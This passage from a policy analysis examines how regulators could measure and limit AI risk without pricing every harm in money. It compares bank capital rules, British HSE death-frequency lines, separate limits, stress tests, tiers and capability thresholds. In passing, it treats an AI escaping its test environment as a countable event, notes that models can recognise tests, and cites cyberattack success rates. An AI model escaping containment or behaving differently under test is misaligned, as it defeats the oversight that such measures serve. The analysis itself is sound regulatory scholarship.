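Several AI risk frameworks combine unlike risks anyway, using weights that are hard to defend. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a dashboard for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. It combines a safety score s with a capability score c, both out of 100:

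combined score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

The dashboard combines safety and capability scores using a weight w that the user chooses, and a higher combined score is better. A very capable model might score 68 against a weaker model's 60 when w is 0.25, but only 52 against 60 when w is 0.5. No observation of either model could show which weight is right.

Averages can also hide the most serious risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates agents from 1 to 3 on twelve kinds of risk and averages the ratings. An agent with one rating of 3 and eleven of 1 averages 1.17, so it looks safer than an agent with three ratings of 2 and nine of 1, which averages 1.25. The framework therefore also keeps the highest rating. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) also reports the highest risk level, along with a count of scenarios at each severity and likelihood.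 Using the highest level avoids adding unlike harms, but a model with one scenario at that level gets the same headline result as a model with ten.

One developer scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying ratings for properties such as frequency, duration and ease of detection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found it unclear how the developer arrived at the ratings. Like the levels in the MIT survey, the scores can at best rank hazards.

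### Buffers, diversification and forecasts

Economists can check whether bank capital meets its standard of covering losses in all but one year in a thousand. The Bank of Finland paper *99.9% - really?* points out that under the Basel II rules only a quarter to a half of the required capital had to be able to absorb losses. It estimates that this part would cover a typical bank's unexpected losses with a probability of 95% to 99%, so a bank might fail as often as once in twenty years. Nobody could do the same calculation for Mehta's top tier, because it is defined in weighted operations and losses are not measured in that unit.

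Without a common loss scale, a regulator could still set a separate limit for each kind of harm. If there is a 1% chance of exceeding each of four limits in a given year, the chance of exceeding at least one is between 1% and 4%, depending on how often the breaches coincide. The regulator could require a 99% chance of staying within all four limits without comparing the harms. But it could not combine the limits into a single buffer, in which money left over from a year without deaths could cover losses from a cyberattack.

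Without a common loss scale, requirements also can't account for diversification. Nagaraj and Lee simulated the financial losses of a company's AI agents, leaving out losses that the company could not recover. A single agent needed $2,245 of capital. In a group of 256 agents with independent faults, each needed $153. When all 256 ran on the same underlying model, each needed $782. These figures again come from made-up inputs, but with a common unit, a regulator can use the same method to calculate how much less capital to require for independent agents, and how much of that reduction is lost when they share a model.

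The calculation would also work for deaths alone, but it fails for a developer with one product that might contribute to deaths and another that might enable fraud. The two products' worst years may rarely coincide, so the developer deserves some credit, but no one can say how much without measuring both harms in the same unit. Adding up ECAR does not help, because two models with the same flaw have the same total as two models with unrelated flaws. Mehta would look for shared flaws separately, for example by checking whether the same trick defeats the safeguards of several developers' models.

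Testing forecasts also becomes harder without a common scale. Suppose a developer predicts 10 deaths and $1 billion of damage, and the year brings no deaths and $3 billion of damage. The forecast was too high for deaths and too low for damage. It was too low overall if a death counts as less than $200 million of damage, and nearly everyone would accept that it does. But if the forecast covered lost trust in elections instead of deaths, people wouldn't agree on how to weigh that against the damage. Testing a forecast of total harm requires a common unit. A common unit isn't enough, though, since bank regulators gave up on banks' own operational-risk models even though every loss was in money.

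The EU's code of practice lets developers choose how to state their risk estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that the code's examples include a score such as "moderate" and a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. A developer could defend a score of "moderate" after almost any outcome, but it would struggle to defend an estimate of a 1% to 2% annual chance of €10 million to €50 million of damage if damage on that scale happened three years in a row.

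### Paying for safeguards and stating a risk appetite

A regulator can compare safeguards against the same harm without putting a price on that harm. A safeguard that prevents five deaths for $50 million is better value than one that prevents four for $60 million. But to decide whether to buy the better safeguard, the regulator has to judge whether preventing a death is worth at least $10 million. If the same $50 million could instead pay for a system that detects AI-written political messages, the regulator must also compare different kinds of harm. With ECAR, the decision is even harder because no one knows what a reduction in weighted operations is worth. If better isolation would halve the research agent's reach for $50 million, the regulator would be buying a reduction of 3.2 × 10²⁵ weighted operations.

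A risk appetite is the amount of risk that an organization is willing to accept. Some industries state it in non-monetary terms. Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation, where failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours, and British nuclear power, where a one-in-10,000 annual risk of death is unacceptable. These rules work because each covers one kind of harm. AI developers' policies also mostly deal with one risk at a time, and Ziosi and colleagues find that the overall level of acceptable risk is unstated or absent in these policies.

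Nagaraj and Lee would set a separate limit for each harm. In a bank, the finance department might set the limit for financial losses, the security chief might set it for leaked data, and the compliance department might set it for broken rules. Nagaraj and Lee develop this into a mathematical theory that measures risk as a set of acceptable safeguards instead of a number.

Separate limits on deaths and damage can lead a regulator to accept a more harmful model and reject a less harmful one. Suppose the limits are 20 deaths and $0.9 billion of damage. The regulator would reject a model expected to cause no deaths and $0.95 billion of damage, but accept one expected to cause 19 deaths and $0.89 billion of damage. At $14.2 million per death, the accepted model's expected harm is about $1.16 billion, over a fifth more than the rejected model's.

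The limits also imply an exchange rate between harms. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, loosening the data limit by one point would save 0.48 units of safeguard costs, and loosening the compliance limit by one point would save 0.30. If the bank is content with both limits, it must regard a point of leaked data as about 1.6 times as bad as a point of broken rules. Otherwise it could tighten one limit, loosen the other and be better off at the same cost.

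### Are bank risk weights any better?

Defenders of a rough AI measure can point out that banking began with rough measures too. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) used only five risk weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. The Committee admitted that choosing between them involved "inevitably some broad-brush judgements". Most loans to companies had a weight of 100%, whether the borrower was large and profitable or close to bankruptcy.

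This is a good answer to anyone who demands precision before regulation starts. But monetary losses can later show that a bank's risk weight is wrong. European rules let banks give Greek government bonds a weight of zero, and in 2012 private holders lost more than half of the bonds' face value. Regulators can ignore such evidence, and European banks can still give euro-area government bonds a zero weight. ECAR would not provide comparable evidence. Mehta concedes that AI has no balance sheet to audit and no market that constantly reprices a developer's risk, so mistakes in the weights could also last longer.

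Another reply is that a false common scale is worse than none, because companies will try to lower the number instead of reducing the harm. The latest Basel rules guard against this by barring banks that use their own models from reporting risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. Mehta proposes similar protections for ECAR, including standard tables for rating autonomy and reach, publication of both the developer's figure and the standard one, and outside audits.

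These protections would catch misreporting, but a developer could also report accurately and still lower its score without reducing the danger. It might replace the research agent with two specialized agents, each trained with half the compute. Each would have an ECAR of 3.2 × 10²⁵ and fall below the strictest tier, even if together they could do as much damage as the original agent. Mehta would set extra requirements according to a developer's total footprint, which would partly address this problem.

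A dollar scale that priced deaths and fraud but not damage to elections would also give developers a reason to neglect that damage. *AI Harmonics* (2025) describes numerical scores for AI harms as "frequently arbitrary or inconsistently assigned" and ranks harms by severity instead. If no one can defend a price for a harm, a separate limit on that harm is safer than an invented price, even though separate limits can lead to odd decisions.

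Mehta also anticipates the objection that ratios and tiers would look rigorous without being so, and would give false assurance. Mehta replies that the measures are a starting point, which pilot exercises should correct or refute. This reply is persuasive when a high score leads to more testing, because the testing produces better information, but it would be much less persuasive if the score determined how many billions of dollars a developer had to hold.

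### Which rules need a common scale?

How much these losses matter depends on the rule.

| Rule | What the regulator has to know | Does it need a common scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a dangerous ability | Whether the model has the ability | No |
| Duty to test models or report incidents | Whether a model or incident meets a trigger | No |
| Limit on one kind of harm | How likely that harm is | Only a unit for that harm |
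| Stricter controls for riskier models | Which models are riskier | Usually, but a rough one may do |
| Cost-benefit test for a safeguard | What the prevented harm is worth | Yes, unless the harm is already in money |
| Charge or reserve in proportion to risk | The size of the total expected or extreme loss | Yes |

A legislature does not need to estimate the dollar cost of an escape to ban AI systems that can copy themselves to other computers. It still has to judge that the danger outweighs the benefits of allowing them, but it makes that judgement once, and the regulator then only has to check whether a system has the ability. A testing requirement is even easier to justify, because an unnecessary test wastes some money and time but does not tie up billions of dollars, as an unnecessary reserve could.

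Mehta's tiers work if models are ranked in roughly the right order. Chatwell's reserve is a sum of money, so its size matters too, at least if it is meant to cover losses. If a regulator halved the dollar value it assigns to a death, from $14.2 million to $7.1 million, imaginary model A would still be safer than model B, and each model could keep the same controls. But a charge proportional to total harm would fall by about 6% for A and 21% for B.

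## What can replace money as the unit of AI risk?

A regulator that cannot justify a price for every harm can measure risk on another scale. These scales range from ones that allow almost as much arithmetic as money does to ones that allow only a yes or a no. Any of them may also imply how much of one harm equals another, without anyone having stated it.

### Counting deaths

Deaths are the obvious unit for an epidemic or an attack on a power grid, and analysts can calculate both VaR and expected shortfall (ES) from them.

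Industrial safety regulators plot deaths on a frequency-number (FN) curve, which shows how often accidents that kill N or more people are expected to happen, for every N. They consider a plant too dangerous if its curve rises above a limit line.

One point on the British line comes from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE considers a major industrial site intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people would happen there more than once in 5,000 years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn, extended that point to a line on which accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer:

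F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N per year

The limit is once in 50,000 years for 500 deaths and once in 10 million years for 100,000 deaths. In the expert forecasts used earlier, once AI matched a top team of virologists, the annual probability of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 1.5%, or 150,000 times the limit.

The comparison is unfair because the limit applies to one site and the forecast covers the whole world. Britain had about 1,400 major hazard sites in 2009. If every site were exactly at the limit, an accident with 100,000 deaths would happen somewhere in Britain about once in 7,000 years. The forecast is still about a hundred times higher than that rate.

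HSE also limits the risk to each individual. Its upper limit for the public is the 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death mentioned earlier for nuclear power, and it regards one in a million as broadly acceptable. The 1-in-227,000 annual risk calculated earlier, for an epidemic whose deaths all fell among Americans, is between these two levels. If the deaths were spread over 8 billion people, each person's annual risk would be about one in 5 million, which is broadly acceptable. A regulator that used only individual risk would therefore treat this catastrophic danger as minor, even though it far exceeds HSE's other limit.

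The slope of the line is a choice too. *Societal risk criteria*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, explains that a steeper line builds in aversion to catastrophes, and that regulators' criteria vary widely. If accidents with ten times as many deaths had to be a hundred times rarer, the limit at 100,000 deaths would be once in 20 billion years. HSE noted that research had questioned such explicit aversion, and told its inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead. But expected deaths don't show how bad the worst cases could be. A plant whose risk was exactly on the British line and that could kill at most 1,000 people would kill about 0.075 people a year on average. If it could kill a million, the average would rise to about 0.14.

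Regulators also use money to decide how much safety to require. When a risk falls between the intolerable and broadly acceptable levels, a British company must reduce it unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and its guidance mentions a suggested cost ceiling of ten times the benefit. A company whose risk is close to the intolerable limit might therefore have to spend up to £16.5 million per death prevented.

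The British limit had a political basis that AI lacks. HSE derived it from the risks around industrial plants at Canvey Island, which Parliament discussed and ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit even a burst dam or a stadium crush. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that no society has agreed on a tolerable level of risk for AI, and that AI's promoters have used arms-race logic instead. A regulator could copy the shape of the British line, but a legislature would have to decide where to put it.

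A count of deaths ignores injuries. Public-health agencies can include them by counting lost years of healthy life. Someone who dies with 50 years left to live loses 50. If surveys suggest that a certain disability removes a fifth of the value of a year, someone who lives with it for 50 years loses ten, so five such injuries equal one death. This measure avoids money but still needs an exchange rate between disability and death, which is one-fifth in this example. Stolen savings and a corrupted election still don't count unless they shorten lives or harm health.

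### Counting one dangerous event

Nuclear regulators can limit how often a reactor's core is damaged instead of counting deaths, since core damage comes before most of the serious harm. US regulators use a benchmark of one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

Engineers estimate the frequency of core damage by multiplying the frequency of an initial failure by the probability of each failure that must follow. If a pipe breaks once in ten years, the main cooling then fails one time in 100 and the backup also fails one time in 100, that chain damages the core once in 100,000 years. The estimate is too low if one cause disables both cooling systems, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. The five severe accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years mentioned earlier amount to one per 4,000 reactor-years, well above the benchmark.

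The equivalent event for AI might be an AI system getting out of its test environment and acting on outside computers without permission. Nobody would need to price the damage, and a limit on how often such escapes happen would be easier to check than a limit on catastrophes. If five developers each had a rate of one escape in 10,000 years, the chance of even one escape among them over four years would be only 0.2%. A claim to such a rate would be hard to defend after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

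However, a harmless escape and a disastrous one score the same on this scale, and it leaves out fraud and persuasion. AI developers also have few failure records for their safeguards comparable to those engineers have for pumps and valves.

HSE published its estimates of nuclear risks even though many experts thought the risks were too uncertain to quantify and too difficult for the public to grasp. It believed that people should have an accurate account of major industrial risks. The same argument supports publishing rough escape rates for AI, as long as developers also publish how uncertain those rates are.

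### A separate limit for each harm

A regulator can also give each harm its own unit and limit. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) did this for hazardous substances in workplace air. If scientists could identify a concentration with minimal risk, HSE set the limit there. Otherwise, a second committee chose a limit by weighing health against cost. Few AI harms have a level that is clearly harmless, so most AI limits would also require weighing harm against cost.

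Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, measured cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to cybercrime losses. This estimate is proportional to the $500 billion baseline they took from GovAI, so it ranges from about $14 billion to $136 billion across GovAI's uncertainty range. They chose most of the other inputs themselves. They gave no figure for biological harm because the evidence was too limited. Measuring each harm in its natural unit avoids having to convert casualties into dollars, but it still requires estimating how likely the harm is.

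Nagaraj and Lee's theory uses a set-valued risk measure, which returns every combination of safeguards that keeps all harms within their limits. The following example simplifies their model and uses invented figures.

A company's AI agents can misdirect money and leak customer records. Without safeguards, the average over the worst 1% of years is $80,000 of lost money and 4,000 leaked records. The company sets limits of $10,000 and 1,000 records. Each unit of human review halves both harms. "Undo" capacity lets the company reverse payments. Each unit halves only the lost money, because nobody can take back a leaked record. Review costs $30,000 a unit and undo capacity costs $20,000.

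| Review | Undo | Money lost | Records leaked | Within both limits? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | $10,000 | 4,000 | No | $60,000 |
| 2 | 0 | $20,000 | 1,000 | No | $60,000 |
| 1 | 2 | $10,000 | 2,000 | No | $70,000 |
| 2 | 1 | $10,000 | 1,000 | Yes | $80,000 |
| 3 | 0 | $10,000 | 500 | Yes | $90,000 |

The acceptable set contains every combination with at least two units of review and at least three units in total. The company can pick the cheapest combination, two units of review and one of undo, without putting a dollar value on a leaked record.

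But the limits imply a rough price, as they did in Nagaraj and Lee's own example. If the company allowed 2,000 leaked records instead of 1,000, it could use one unit of review and two of undo and save $10,000. By refusing, it values preventing each extra leak at $10 or more. If it allowed only 500, it would need three units of review and pay $10,000 more. By refusing that too, it values preventing each of those 500 leaks at $20 or less. Anyone who chose both limits deliberately has therefore priced a leaked record at between $10 and $20.

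In a simulation with two safeguards, Nagaraj and Lee limited the 99% VaR of financial losses to $2,500. Under this limit, 53% of the combinations they tried were acceptable, and the share fell to 38% when they made the attacker one and a half times as strong. When they applied the same limit to ES, no combination was acceptable, because a few irreversible payments of around $80,000 dominated the average.

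It is useful to learn that no option meets the risk limit, and an analyst can sometimes predict this. Suppose 0.59% of sessions include an irreversible payment of at least $50,000. Those sessions could make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss there would be at least about $29,500, far above the $2,500 limit. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the only way to meet the limit is to make about 99% of such payments impossible. Their proof assumes that human review cannot stop these payments, although it stopped some in their simulation. A regulator should test that assumption before concluding that review is useless.

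### Risk budgets

A risk budget divides the total risk an organization accepts among the sources of that risk. Banks do this when they split an overall loss limit among their trading desks. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a risk budget for a deployed AI system, with separate shares for its data, hardware and model.

The monitoring program predicts how the AI system will behave and compares the prediction with what the system does. When the two differ, the program estimates which of the three sources is probably responsible and updates the risk rating of each. It can then restrict the source it identified. For example, if a medical chatbot began to recommend wrong doses, the program might attribute the change to a new set of documents and remove them.

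Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm. With a loss figure for every outcome, a regulator could compare and add up harms of any kind. But they do not specify how to weigh a death against a leaked record, and their program never measures the loss directly. They divide the budget by source rather than by type of harm, so the relative weights of different harms are all set within the loss function. They prove that a system can stay within its budgets with a chosen probability, but only if effective interventions are available and the ratings are accurate enough, which can't be checked without measuring the harm.

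Dividing the budget can also mean that a system fails while one with a higher total risk passes. Suppose the limits for data, hardware and model are 4, 2 and 4. A system with estimated risks of 5, 1 and 2 fails because it exceeds the data limit, even though its total of 8 is below the overall limit of 10. Another system with risks of 4, 2 and 4 passes with a total of 10.

### Stress tests without probabilities

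US bank supervisors ask whether a bank would survive a severe recession, without first agreeing on how likely the recession is. *R-BED* applies the same idea to AI systems. It separates stressed loss, the loss in one severe but plausible scenario, from expected loss and tail measures such as VaR and ES. A low expected loss cannot make up for a bad stress result, and every potential harm that is severe or irreversible needs at least one stress scenario.

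For example, a regulator might ask a developer to assume that a flaw makes its agents send false payments at 1,000 companies on the same morning. The regulator would then ask whether the developer could detect the problem within an hour, stop every agent and restore the accounts. For an election, the regulator might suppose that someone is running 100,000 fake voters on the developer's model, and ask how quickly the developer could shut them down. Both tests have a pass mark, and neither requires putting a price on public trust.

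If the evidence leaves a claim about a severe harm unresolved, the framework does not allow the company to fully deploy the system. Ordinary testing can resolve only some claims. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens in fewer than one in 1,000 uses, a tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble real use, which is hard to ensure when models can recognize tests. *R-BED* is still a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions.

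Scenarios reduce the need for probabilities but do not remove it, because someone has to decide which scenarios are plausible. A developer may be able to handle failures at 1,000 companies but not at 10,000, and choosing which to test requires judging how likely each is. Setting the pass marks also involves trade-offs, since a regulator that allows an hour to stop false payments and a week to stop fake voters has decided how much of each harm to accept.

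A reverse stress test starts from an unacceptable result and works back to its causes. Nagaraj and Lee use one to check a limit of one irreversible catastrophe per 1,000 sessions. That limit would allow a company with a million sessions a year to cause 1,000 catastrophes a year. This check needs only multiplication, and regulators should apply it to any limit stated per use.

### Tiers and capability thresholds

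Tiers sort AI systems into ordered groups, each with its own safeguards. Laboratories already use such a scheme for pathogens, with four biosafety levels that require increasingly strict containment.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) reports the advice of an expert meeting in Oxford that developers should estimate probability and severity where they can. Where the error bars are too wide, they should use scenarios, with the full disaster as the top tier and partial versions below. They should use tiers of capability only where scenarios also fail. The report considers cybersecurity the best candidate for numerical estimates, because companies already report incidents and small attacks will probably come before large ones. It describes damage to the information environment and to fundamental rights as inherently qualitative.

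This order is sensible, but numerical tiers also imply exchange rates between harms. In one illustration from the report, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm are both acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm are both unacceptable. If the tiers follow expected harm, serious harm must be between 17 and 95 times as bad as minor harm (85 divided by 5, and 95 divided by 1).

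Capability thresholds are the last resort among replacements for money, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that they are the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds are a proxy for risk and don't specify how likely or severe the harm is. Their advantage is that developers can test a model against them before release, without waiting for harm to occur.

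The wording can be too vague for this to work. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed one of the company's biological thresholds. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a measurable threshold for cyberattacks. A model would need stronger safeguards if it could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network using a fixed amount of computation. In tests on models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six. GPT-5.5 triggered the cyber threshold in OpenAI's policy, but Mythos Preview's stronger result triggered no threshold because Anthropic's policy had none for cyberattacks.

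Anterola and colleagues would act only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, which is meant to guard against a lucky run. It doesn't, because with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts would have an 18% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 100. Because the number of attempts affects the result this much, they are right to want testers to fix it in advance.

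Many developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a shifting baseline can hide a rise in total risk. If each release adds 10% to the risk from the models already available, each increase looks small, but after ten releases the total risk is 2.6 times what it was.

### A severe flat charge

Bank regulators sometimes require capital against a whole exposure instead of trying to measure its risk. The Basel Committee's crypto-asset standard gives some holdings a risk weight of 1,250%. At the 8% minimum capital ratio, a bank with $10 million of these assets needs $10 million of capital. The rule works without a loss distribution because a bank that has bought an asset cannot lose more than the asset's full value.

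An AI model has no such maximum. If a regulator required a reserve equal to a model's annual revenue, a developer that earned $2 billion from the model would set aside $2 billion. That is about 0.14% of the $1.42 trillion loss from the epidemic, so the reserve would serve as a deterrent rather than a fund for victims.

A reserve set as a share of revenue could still encourage developers to measure risk. Suppose the reserve falls to 5% of revenue once a developer has shown that its model's main risks are measurable and small. That would free $1.9 billion. If holding that money in reserve costs the developer 10% a year, good evidence would be worth up to $190 million a year. Weak evidence that satisfied the regulator would be worth just as much, so someone independent would have to check the evidence.

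A flat charge avoids comparing unmeasured harms by treating them all alike. A model that might help start an epidemic would face the same rate as one that might mislead voters. When the possible harm is extreme, a ban or a strict limit on use is more suitable than a charge that a rich developer can afford.

### What each alternative restores

The table leaves out CENTRY, because its budgets already assume a common scale.

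| Operation | Death counts | Separate limits | Stress tests | Tiers and capability thresholds | Flat charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank two models | By deaths only | If one is worse on every harm | If only one passes | If they are in different tiers | No |
| Add up different harms | Fatal harms only | No | No | No | No |
| Give credit for diversification | For deaths | Within each harm | No | No | No |
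| Test forecasts against events | For deaths | One harm at a time | No | Only if tiers state probabilities | No |
| Compare safeguards | By deaths prevented | By the cost of meeting every limit | By whether the system then passes | By whether the tier changes | No |
| State a risk appetite | As a limit line | As one limit per harm | As scenarios to survive | As a highest permitted tier | No |
| Set the size of a reserve | No | No | Only for losses in money | No | Yes, but not in proportion to harm |
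| Where the exchange rate is | Other harms count as zero | In the choice of limits | In the scenarios and pass marks | In which harms share a tier | All unmeasured harms count the same |
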